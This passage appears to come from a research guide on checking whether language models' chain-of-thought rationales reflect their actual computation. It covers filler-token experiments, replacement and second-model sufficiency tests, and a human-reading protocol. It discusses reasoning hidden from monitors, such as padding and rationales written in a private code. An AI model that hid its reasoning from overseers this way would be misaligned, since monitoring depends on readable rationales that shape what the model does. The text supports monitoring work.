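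Later tests found that filler tokens can also help models without such training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) notes that an early experiment with commercial models found no benefit from dots, but that Ryan Greenblatt found one in more recent models. With 300 counting tokens as filler, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that chain three facts rose from 18% to 34%. In the paper's own experiments, the benefit grew with the amount of filler, then levelled off, and shrank when the filler was very long.

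The effect depends heavily on the task and the filler. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested Qwen3-235B on three synthetic tasks. Every kind of filler helped the model count variables, but none helped with arithmetic. In multiplication, Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5%, while lists of animals, fruits or colours cut accuracy to almost zero. No filler worked as well as ordinary written reasoning.

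This complicates the replacement test. If accuracy collapses when a list of animals replaces the rationale, the list may have disrupted the model, even if the original text was just as empty. A researcher should therefore try several kinds of filler and use the one that gives the highest accuracy. If any of them preserves the answer, the model did not need the content of its rationale.

Removing padding can reduce accuracy, so a trainer who cares only about answers may want to keep it even if readers find it useless. But padding is a problem for anyone who reads the rationales to check the model, because it doesn't show the computation the model does while generating it.

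### Giving the rationale to another model

None of these tests shows whether the text would help a reader. To check this, the researcher can delete the final answer and any sentence that states it, then ask another model to answer from the question and the rationale. This is the idea behind simulatability and Yu and colleagues' sufficiency measure. The researcher should compare the results with those from the question alone and, as in REV, from a restatement that contains no reasoning.

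Suppose the second model gets 40% of questions right from the question alone, 42% with a restatement and 75% with the rationales. Then the rationales clearly contain useful information. If it instead gets 95% right from the question alone, the test can show very little. The second model should therefore be one that usually fails these questions without help.

The results can disagree with those of the earlier tests. A rationale in a private code may be essential to the model that wrote it but useless to another model. A clear explanation would be useful to another model even if the one that wrote it no longer needs it. Such an explanation is good enough for teaching people, but monitoring requires text that is readable and also has some influence on what the model does.

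### A protocol for human readers

Automatic scores detect only the faults their designers had in mind, as the near-synonyms in PURE showed. Somebody therefore has to read samples, and a fixed routine keeps the reader from just looking for good examples. The routine below is a suggestion that nobody has tested as a whole.

1. At each checkpoint worth keeping, draw 60 random responses from those with correct answers. Add the ten longest, the ten most repetitive and the ten with the highest process reward, and keep these separate from the random ones.
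2. Mix in 20 responses from the model before training. Hide all scores and checkpoint numbers from the readers.
3. Delete the final answer and any sentence that states it. Ask the reader to write down the answer that the remaining text supports, or "none". This step matters because the human raters in Hase and colleagues' study favoured explanations that leaked the answer.
4. Ask the reader to mark the last sentence that added anything new, then to label the rationale as sound, wrong, repetitive, vacuous, padded or broken off.
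5. Have two people label the same responses independently before they discuss any disagreements.
6. When a new kind of filler turns up, write an automatic count for it and run that count over the earlier checkpoints to find out when it began.

Only the random responses can show how common a fault is. If none of the 60 is degenerate, the true rate among correct responses is probably below 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 clean responses, which is a lot of reading if each is several thousand words long.
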